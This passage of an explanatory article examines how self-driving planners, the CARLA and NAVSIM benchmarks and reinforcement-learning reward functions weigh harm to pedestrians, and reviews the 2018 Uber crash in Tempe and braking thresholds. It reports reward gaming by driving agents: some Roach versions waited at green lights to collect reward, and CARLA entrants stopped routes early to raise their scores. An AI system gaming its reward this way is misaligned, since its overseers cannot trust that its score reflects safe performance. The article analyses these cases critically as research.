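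The exponent γ shrinks the maximin cost. The preprint requires only that γ be at least 1, and the dissertation describes it as determined empirically, so that the average maximin cost falls in a similar range to the other costs. An exponent of 15, for example, would turn a harm of 0.5 into 0.00003 and a harm of 0.2 into almost nothing, but it would turn 0.9 into 0.2, which is still far larger than any ordinary risk. The maximin term can therefore match the other terms on average and still dominate in front of a fast truck, while having almost no effect in a car park.

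This also affects what the survey's weights mean. Participants saw probabilities of up to 100%, so risks and harms were of similar size, and a weight of 0.35 on the worst harm expressed a real preference. In traffic, the effect of that weight depends on the exponent, which participants were not asked about.

### Discounting the rule-breaker

The responsibility term gives each person a value *r* between 0 and 1. The person's risk counts in full toward the total when *r* is 0 and half as much when *r* is 0.5.

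The planner bases responsibility on three factors. First, it calculates the area each road user could reach within the limits of physics and traffic law. A collision outside that area suggests that the person broke a rule. Second, it considers who had room to avoid the crash, as the driver behind usually does in a rear-end collision. Third, it assigns a small responsibility to anyone in a motor vehicle, according to the vehicle's mass, because heavier vehicles are more dangerous to others. This last idea is close to Kauppinen's. If it applied to the occupant in the truck example, *r* would have to exceed one third to keep the car away from the cyclist on its own. The team leaves the values to future research.

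Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the discount encourages responsible behaviour, for instance by deterring pedestrians who would step out knowing that the car will stop. That assumes pedestrians know about the discount. They also concede that someone may run into the road out of carelessness or because an attacker is chasing them, and the car cannot distinguish the two cases. The car may also wrongly treat a driver as at fault for swerving to avoid a vehicle that its sensors cannot detect.

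The team wants to discount a rule-breaker's risk without punishing them, so the car should never try to endanger a rule-breaker when nobody benefits. The preprint's formula does not guarantee this, because it divides total risk by the number of risks but not the discount. With four risks on the list, anyone whose *r* is above 0.25 would have a negative weight, and the planner would improve its score by endangering them. The dissertation fixes the error by dividing both. Even then, the equality term can make a weight negative. With the survey's weights, this happens to a rule-breaker whose risk is the lowest on the list once *r* exceeds about 0.55.

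### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The team tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The team compared an "ethical" planner, with equal weights, with a "selfish" one that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner kept the car's own risks about as low as the selfish one did, and risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower.

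When the team added up the harm from the crashes that actually happened in the simulation, most of this advantage disappeared. Vulnerable road users suffered about the same harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers blame inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and ran each term by itself. The table shows the harm from all crashes, where 1 is the worst possible harm to one party. The column for other vehicles is his figure for all other road users minus his figure for vulnerable road users.

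| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

This time the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car, but by his own figures, people in other vehicles took on more of it (1.07) than the car did (0.51).

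Most of the reduction in harm to vulnerable road users came from minimising total risk, which brought it down to 1.58 without any term for fairness. Adding equality and maximin lowered it by a further 0.08 but raised the total by 0.31. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but it increased the harm to the car by more than half and hardly reduced the harm to other road users as a whole. Maximin alone was barely better than ignoring risk.

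These numbers come from few crashes. A single crash can add at most 1 to the harm of a vulnerable road user, so a difference of 0.08 could come from one slightly milder collision, and the gap between the combined and selfish planners could come from as few as two collisions. The scenarios are also much harder than normal driving. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad problems, the winning planners solved between 36% and 50% of them.

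The maximum acceptable risk made more difference than the fairness terms. Adding a limit of one hundred-thousandth to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, with little effect on how the groups shared it. A limit ten times stricter brought total harm back up to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulated road users, who follow fixed paths and do not brake for a car that slows down or stops.

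Because of those fixed paths, he could not test the responsibility term. When nobody else reacts, avoiding a collision is always up to the self-driving car. The simulation also assumed that the car detects everyone, so its collision probabilities reflect uncertainty about where people will go but not about whether they are there.

The team released its software as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, with settings for all three planners, so others can repeat the test. Wei and Wang compared the original planner with a modified version in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios (*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, 2023). The original reached its goal in 70.7% of them, with a total harm of 22.35, of which 3.11 fell on vulnerable road users. Harm to this group was twice as high as in Geisslinger's run, which suggests that the results depend heavily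 on the settings.

Wei and Wang then added a penalty for high total risk and improved the forecasts. Total harm fell to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose to 3.45. They suspect the weight on their new penalty caused this rise, but the experiment cannot confirm it because they changed the forecasts at the same time.

### Risk as the other driver sees it

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner calculates risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. They also write that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side, which seems wrong, since the harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values. They are right about probability, because the planner uses its own uncertainty about other people's movements and doesn't account for how well those people can predict the car.

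Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through a slower driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car may calculate a low risk because it uses its own plan in the calculation, but the other driver has no warning. The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues built assumes that others expect roughly the path the car has planned. The less predictable it rates the car, the wider the range of movements it assumes they must allow for.

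When turning left at a T-junction, the car went ahead of an approaching vehicle if the planner counted only the car's own risk, and waited if it also counted the other driver's. When merging, the car accelerated into a narrow gap if the planner assumed that others could predict the car well, and slowed down and took a larger gap further back if it assumed they could not.

Since the simulated traffic never reacted to the car, the experiment could not show whether being predictable prevents crashes. The overall results also depend heavily on one invented T-junction, which was used in 547 of the 683 scenarios. A real car would have to estimate its own predictability, and one that overestimated it would push into gaps and put other people at greater risk.

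### Learning from the same costs

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the Munich harm model and its terms for total risk, equality and maximin to train a driving agent by trial and error. The agent, called EthicAR, earns rewards for ordinary driving while keeping its accumulated risk cost below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

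Dangerous moments are rare in such recordings, so the risk cost is nearly always close to zero and gives the agent little to learn from. EthicAR therefore replays the experiences it predicted worst more often. This over-represents rare events, and the results suggest that doing so matters as much as the cost function.

With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 when EthicAR trained on everyone's risk and 0.099 when it trained only on its own. An agent with no risk cost scored 0.398. EthicAR's own risk was also lower when it trained on everyone's (0.029 against 0.041). Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving protects the car too, whereas in the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues it left the car slightly worse off. Li and Okhrin's evidence is mixed, because with the loosest limit the car was safer when EthicAR trained only on its own risk. The results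 also varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the 0.071 average.

In one scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a traffic jam in the opposite lane. The agent without a risk cost tries to squeeze past, while EthicAR stays behind. But agents failed to learn fairness from the cost when Li and Okhrin removed either the selective replay or the part of the network that stores information from earlier moments. Under the strictest limit, training these agents on everyone's risk left other road users in more danger than selfish training did.

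EthicAR has an ordinary reward function alongside the risk cost. It earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle. It loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road.

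## What benchmark scores and reward functions charge for hitting a pedestrian

EthicAR's penalty for hitting a pedestrian is one and a half times its penalty for hitting a vehicle. A ratio like this is an exchange rate, which shows how much of one outcome an objective accepts in return for another. Anyone can calculate exchange rates from a published formula without running the software. Such formulas are easiest to find in benchmarks, which rank driving software from different research teams on the same simulated or recorded traffic.

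### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open driving simulator. Its public leaderboard ranks driving programs, or agents, on long routes through simulated towns. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, the score for a route is the percentage completed, *R*, multiplied by a penalty factor, *P*:

$$\text{score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

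Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is how many times the agent commits infraction *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is that infraction's coefficient. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* explains that versions 1.0 and 2.0 instead multiplied the score by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. The last two columns show how many of each infraction lower the score as much as hitting one pedestrian.

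| Infraction | Old factor | Coefficient in 2.1 | Equal to one pedestrian, old | Equal to one pedestrian, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.4 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.11 | 4 |

Under the old rules, an agent that ran two red lights kept 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its score, almost the same as an agent that hit one pedestrian. The new version raised the penalty for hitting a pedestrian relative to every other penalty in the table. It is now two and a half times the penalty for running a red light, but still less than twice the penalty for hitting a lamp post.

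According to the leaderboard's rules, the coefficients reflect severity, but the rules don't show how the values were derived. The coefficient of 0.4 for running a red light makes it as bad as a 40% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The real danger is surely far lower, so the formula penalizes either red-light violations too heavily or pedestrian collisions too lightly. If the agent does hit someone while running the light, it also receives the collision penalty.

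The results file has separate entries for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and the fixed layout of the town, but none for cyclists. Hitting a cyclist presumably counts as hitting a vehicle and is penalized less than hitting a pedestrian.

The penalty also shrinks as an agent commits more infractions. On a completed route, an agent loses 50 points for hitting its first pedestrian, about 17 for the second and about 8 for the third. If it has already run five red lights, it loses only about 8 points for hitting its first pedestrian.

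### Why CARLA changed the formula

An agent that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 100 × ½, or 50. It therefore ranks above any agent that drives less than half the route without an infraction, such as one that stops after 45% and scores 45. On CARLA's validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, hitting a pedestrian lowers a finishing agent's score as much as leaving about 6 kilometres undriven.

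Both versions of the formula give these two scores. They differ for agents that commit many infractions, as nearly all did on the long routes. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what the old formula rewarded. If an agent's infractions multiply its score by *I* for every kilometre, and it completes a fraction *x* of a route *L* kilometres long, its expected score is

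$$100\,x\,I^{xL}, \qquad \text{which is highest at } x = -\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

Their own agent had an *I* of about 0.43 on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, so it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 kilometres. They programmed it to stop after 1.5 and came first and second in the two tracks of the 2024 CARLA challenge. On the validation routes, stopping early raised the agent's score from 0.96 to 5.10, although it completed 11% of the distance instead of 69%. They reported this as a flaw in the metric. No agent scored as much as 7 out of 100 under version 2.0. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) also attributes the advantage of stopping early to the multiplied penalties.

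The CARLA Leaderboard announced its new scoring formula for March 2025, explaining that under the old one "continuing to move risks higher penalties than staying still". Under version 2.1, an agent that commits infractions at a steady rate always raises its score by continuing to drive.

Consider an agent that hits one pedestrian per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it stops after one kilometre, having hit one pedestrian, it scores 5 under either formula. If it finishes the route and hits ten, it scores 0.1 under the old formula and 9.1 under the new one. On a real street, a car this bad should stop. But the leaderboard's organisers wanted teams to improve their agents' driving instead of looking for the best moment to stop, and the new formula serves that purpose better.

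Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which uses infractions per kilometre instead of the total number of infractions. This agent would get 50 points for finishing under the original factor of 0.5 per pedestrian, or 10 under the harsher factor of 0.1 that they used in their own tests. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted their score for CARLA's long validation routes but kept the official score for other CARLA benchmarks.

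### NAVSIM's collision term

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The software sees camera images and plans the next four seconds of driving, and a simulator then checks the plan against what the people and vehicles around the car did. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, set out the terms of the original score:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

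*NC* ("no at-fault collisions") is 1 if there are none, 0.5 after one collision with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 after a collision with a pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle. *DAC* is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. The fraction averages scores for progress along the route (*EP*), staying more than 0.9 seconds from a collision (*TTC*) and comfort (*C*).

A collision is the car's fault if it hits something stationary, if it hits anything with its front, or if its side is struck while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane. Being hit from behind doesn't count. The designers had a good reason for this rule, because the other road users replay their recorded movements, so a recorded car will drive into a test car that has braked. But the rule also means that the car isn't penalized under this term if a pedestrian walks into its side while it is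 keeping to its lane outside an intersection.

No amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian within a scene, because the whole score is zero. Exchange rates return when the benchmark averages thousands of scenes. For software that otherwise drives perfectly, one scene in which it hits a pedestrian costs as much as:

- one scene in which it hits a car, or in which a corner of the car leaves the drivable area;
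- two scenes in which it hits a traffic cone;
- 2.4 scenes in which it makes no progress;
- six uncomfortable scenes.

The best software now nearly matches human drivers on this score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that the human drivers in the recordings get 94.8 out of 100 and lose points almost entirely for making less progress than a reference planner. *CLOVER* (2026) reached 94.5. A system could lose 0.3 points either by hitting someone in about 38 of the 12,000 test scenes or by making 0.7% less progress in every scene. The total score doesn't show which of these happened, although the benchmark also publishes each term separately.

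*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, NAVSIM v2. Many researchers still report results on both versions, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) does. Version 2 still scores collisions with static objects differently from collisions with road users, and it adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The first version had no penalty for running a red light, because faulty labels often showed the human driver running one. In version 2, running a red light reduces the score for the scene to zero, the same penalty as for hitting a pedestrian.

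Version 2 also tests how the software recovers from slightly different positions, and lets other vehicles react to the car. Pedestrians still follow their recorded paths, so they don't stop for the car or jump out of its way.

Another change judges the software against the human driver in the recorded scene. If that driver broke a rule, the software is not penalised for breaking it too. This filter avoids punishing the software for faulty labels or for sensible manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. It also covers the 0.9-second margin, so if the human driver passed a pedestrian too closely, the software can do the same without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". After the benchmark's maintainers corrected the filter's code, CLOVER's score on one set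 of tests rose from 87.2 to 90.4 with no change in its driving.

### Would the reward function rather crash than park?

Researchers had long used similar numbers to train agents by trial and error, often with much smaller penalties for a crash. For their 2021 audit, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on this kind of training and studied 10 closely, usually writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

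One test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. They could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine of the reward functions, and seven gave more to the car that crashed. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

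The agent in CIRL, a self-driving system from 2018, earned points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, and lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 kilometres per hour, it earned 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. A crash ended the trip, so the agent also lost the points it would have earned on the rest of the route, but halfway through a one-kilometre trip it already had 18,000. After deducting points for the collision and for crossing into the opposite lane, Knox and colleagues gave a trip that ended in a crash at that point a score of 16,900, and a parked car a score of 0. Near the end of the route, the agent would have lost little more than the 100 points for hitting a pedestrian.

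For the two reward functions that favoured the parked car, the researchers asked how much risk of a crash each would accept. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. If *G* is the total reward for a drive, the indifference point is the *p* at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

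At any higher chance of success, the reward function favours driving. There are then *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route, so the distance driven per crash is

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\times \text{route length}$$

LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, had the strictest of the nine reward functions. It deducted points for time and acceleration, and its crash penalty grew with the square of the car's speed. A successful trip was worth −31, staying parked −120 and a crash about −2,342. (The paper gives the crash as −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed, but its value for *p* matches the larger penalty.) This makes *p* about 0.96, or 25 successful trips for every crash. Since each trip covered about 40 metres, driving scored better than staying parked even if the car crashed once every 1.02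 kilometres. For the other reward function that favoured the parked car, the figure was 110 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. LeTS-Drive's reward function would permit crashes 2,000 times as often. None of the nine reward functions therefore required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. These estimates are rough because they depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but different assumptions are unlikely to close a gap this large.

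Some designers deliberately keep crash penalties low, because a high penalty early in training may teach the agent not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves.

The comparison with a parked car and the indifference point are two of eight checks that the paper proposes. Two others also look for definite faults:

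- **Unsafe shaping** means giving points for behaviour that designers expect to help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, without making sure that this doesn't change which driving is best. At least 13 of the 19 papers gave points for behaviour of this kind, and none of the eight that the researchers studied closely showed that it was safe.
- **Loopholes** are ways to earn points by driving badly, such as circling to collect the same reward for progress again and again.

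The remaining four are warning signs: a formula omits an important outcome, it counts an outcome twice, its designers tuned it by trial and error, or the paper doesn't fully describe the task. All eight teams that explained their process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove well, so the penalty for a collision depended partly on what made training work. Only one of the 10 papers fully described its task.

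Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. A reward function in dollars would make the relative value of each outcome explicit, though people could still disagree about those values.

Crude penalties remained common after the audit. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found that many reward functions applied a single penalty to any collision, treating a gentle bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Only a few distinguished between pedestrians, vehicles and objects.

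### The same test on today's benchmarks

CARLA's current scoring can also rank an agent that hits a pedestrian above one that never sets off. The agent that never sets off scores 0, while one that hits a pedestrian halfway along the route and goes no further gets 50 points for distance, halved to 25 for the collision.

NAVSIM's score does better. A parked car makes no progress but can still earn full marks for safety and comfort, which gives it 7/12, or 0.58, under the original formula. Hitting a pedestrian scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 1. A plan with up to a 42% chance of hitting a pedestrian within four seconds would therefore have a higher expected score than staying parked, if it otherwise went perfectly. With the weights in version 2, the limit is 31%.

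Nobody designed these scores to decide when a real car should drive, and a benchmark can rank software sensibly even if its formula would be a terrible guide to driving. A ranking that put parked cars at the top would be useless, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that scores on NAVSIM v2 predict performance on real roads. This defense of the scores is weaker when researchers train planners on the score itself.

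### Planners trained on the score

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) designed the reward function in *CaRL* to match CARLA's score closely. The agent can earn 100 points for completing its route, and earns them more slowly while it breaks minor rules such as the speed limit. Colliding with something or running a red light ends the trip and deducts one point, so the agent loses that point plus any it could still have earned. That comes to 51 points halfway along the route and 2 with 1% left. At any given stage of the route, the penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a car or running a red light, although CARLA's own formula penalizes them differently.

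In Knox and colleagues' test, this reward function gives the crash 49 points and staying parked 0. Yet the trained agent, CaRL, hit only 0.01 pedestrians per kilometre in simulation, while Roach, an earlier agent with a more elaborate reward, hit 0.45. CaRL trained on far more driving, so its reward function isn't the only reason for the difference. A capable agent can usually finish the route without hitting anyone, which scores higher than crashing or staying parked. The relative sizes of the rewards and penalties matter when the agent can't avoid every bad outcome or has to take a risk to make progress.

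Roach's reward also had a loophole. The agent earned reward for standing still at red lights, so some versions learned to wait at green ones until they turned red. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a simpler reward partly to prevent this sort of behaviour, but they have not shown that their agent can drive a real car.

Several planners from 2026 learn from NAVSIM's score. *Driving on Registers* uses the benchmark's default weights in training, and *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to build its reward and to evaluate the result. *FactorDrive* (2026) adds the score to a measure of how closely the planned path follows the human driver's. Each is worth up to 1, so a path that hits a pedestrian can still earn up to half the available points by resembling the human's path. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives imitation a weight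 of only 0.1, to put safety ahead of style, and bases its other weights on the relative importance of the benchmark's terms.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested the version 2 score as a reward and found that it gives a planner that makes many mistakes little to learn from, because a collision, running a red light or leaving the road reduces the whole reward to zero. The researchers also tried a reward that added up four separate terms. One set of weights gave 0.8 to a single term and shared the remaining 0.2 among the other three. They tuned these weights to how the planner behaved after its earlier training, not to how much harm each failure would do.

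All of these planners come from research. Employees of NVIDIA and Bosch helped write the NAVSIM v2 paper, so people in the industry know its weights, but that doesn't mean that any car on the road uses them. Waymo and Zoox have described their software's modules and independent safety checks, but not how much weight the software gives to hitting a pedestrian compared with hitting a vehicle. The example figures in Google's 2015 patent imply that hitting a pedestrian is 5 times as bad as hitting an oncoming vehicle. The ratio for pedestrians and vehicles is 1.43 in CARLA and 1 in NAVSIM.

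## The 2018 Tempe crash and the cost of false alarms

Besides setting the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, engineers have to decide how sure the software must be that somebody is there before the car brakes. This decision implies how many needless stops they would accept to avoid hitting one person.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

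### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing a lit road from the central median, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs prohibited crossing there, although the median had a brick feature that looked like a path.

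| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
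| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |

Radar detected her when the car was more than 100 metres away, and full braking could have stopped it in about two seconds. But the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. After tracking her across the road for three seconds, it classified her as a stationary bicycle.

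The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other." It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

### Pedestrians only at crosswalks

The NTSB writes that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, and that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But according to other parts of its report, the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere. Away from crosswalks, it did not assign them the goal of crossing, though it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them pedestrians. People who crossed elsewhere therefore depended on being labelled consistently, and Herzberg, who was walking beside a bicycle, never was.

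This was an implicit value choice. Software that predicts crossings only at crosswalks gives passengers a smoother ride, because the car slows less often for people who stay on the kerb, but it puts people who cross elsewhere in more danger.

Herzberg's duty to yield under Arizona law is a weak justification for the design, because the same law requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian, and a rule about who must yield is a poor predictor of where people walk. Uber knew that people cross between crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for them, and the operators encountered them routinely. In a statement attached to the report, the Board's vice chairman noted that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between intersections.

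Whether a car brakes for someone still depends on how its software classifies them. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a simulated emergency brake that reacts to seven classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. None of these is for wheelchairs, so the brake works for a wheelchair user only if the detector labels the user a person.

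### One second without braking

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, defined as a situation that called for very hard or very abrupt braking. During that second, the software could check the danger and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the wait began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

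After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

The delay used up most of the remaining time, but removing it alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

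The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It did not have to stop to avoid her, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also found on a closed track that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably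 before hitting it.

### The operator and the probable cause

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

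The Board therefore found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board does not assign legal blame. Its chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

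In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking because the report itself explains that people lose vigilance when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. The objection is a persuasive criticism of Uber's safety plan, but it does not excuse the operator for watching television at the wheel.

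### How sure should a car be before it brakes?

Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a person is in the car's path. *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of failing to brake for a person, and *C*<sub>false</sub> is the cost of braking for nobody. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>false</sub>. If it drives on, the expected cost is *pC*<sub>miss</sub>. It should brake when driving on costs more:

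$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives the same rule for collision alarms. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the paper's example, the threshold is a collision probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

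Given a threshold, the formula also shows how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. A threshold of 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad, and a threshold of 20% implies that it is only 4 times as bad. If the software correctly estimates a 10% chance that a person is in the car's path on 1,000 occasions, a car with the 1% threshold brakes every time, 900 times unnecessarily, while a car with the 20% threshold never brakes and hits 100 people. Engineers who choose a threshold therefore also choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, even if they only meant to stop the car from braking too often.

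Some published thresholds imply surprising exchange rates between collisions and needless stops. The emergency brake in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) can intervene only when the probability of a collision is above 50% and a second test is also met. On its own, a 50% threshold implies that hitting a pedestrian is no worse than a needless stop. Hiratsuka and colleagues also use a cut-off of 0.5, but apply it to the detector's confidence score. The formula requires a true probability, so inferring an exchange rate from that cut-off would require checking how often detections with a given score are correct.

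The formula assumes that braking prevents all of the harm. If braking leaves some harm, *C*<sub>left</sub>, only the difference counts. A general version in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heartbeat, gives

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+(C_{\text{miss}}-C_{\text{left}})}$$

If braking only halves the harm, a 1% threshold for braking rises to about 2%. It reaches 100% only if braking does no good. Uber chose not to have its cars brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and therefore treated a slower impact as no better than a fast one, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower one.

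Uber's best defence of its caution about braking was that a human operator could step in. If operators caught nine out of ten people the software ignored, the expected harm from a miss would fall to a tenth, and a 1% threshold for braking could reasonably rise to about 9%. This defence holds only if operators are watching the road.

### Who pays for a false alarm

There are stronger reasons to avoid false alarms than the crash suggests. Hard braking can injure passengers or cause a vehicle behind to hit the car, and people may stop trusting a car that keeps braking for no reason. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking.

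Zoox's cars provide more direct evidence. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, found that hard braking by these cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Claims Journal (2025) reported that two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions, and that Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. According to the NHTSA recall notice, one fault was that the cars braked unexpectedly hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. A lower threshold for braking may protect a cyclist in front of the car by endangering a motorcyclist behind it.

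The emergency brake built by Hiratsuka and colleagues made the same trade-off in simulation. In the first run of 150 scenes, it cut those with an at-fault collision from 35 to 12, but scenes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car rose from 15 to 25. The benchmark does not count those rear-end collisions as the car's fault. The researchers warn that abrupt braking is a real hazard, and that they tuned the brake on the same scenes they used to test it.

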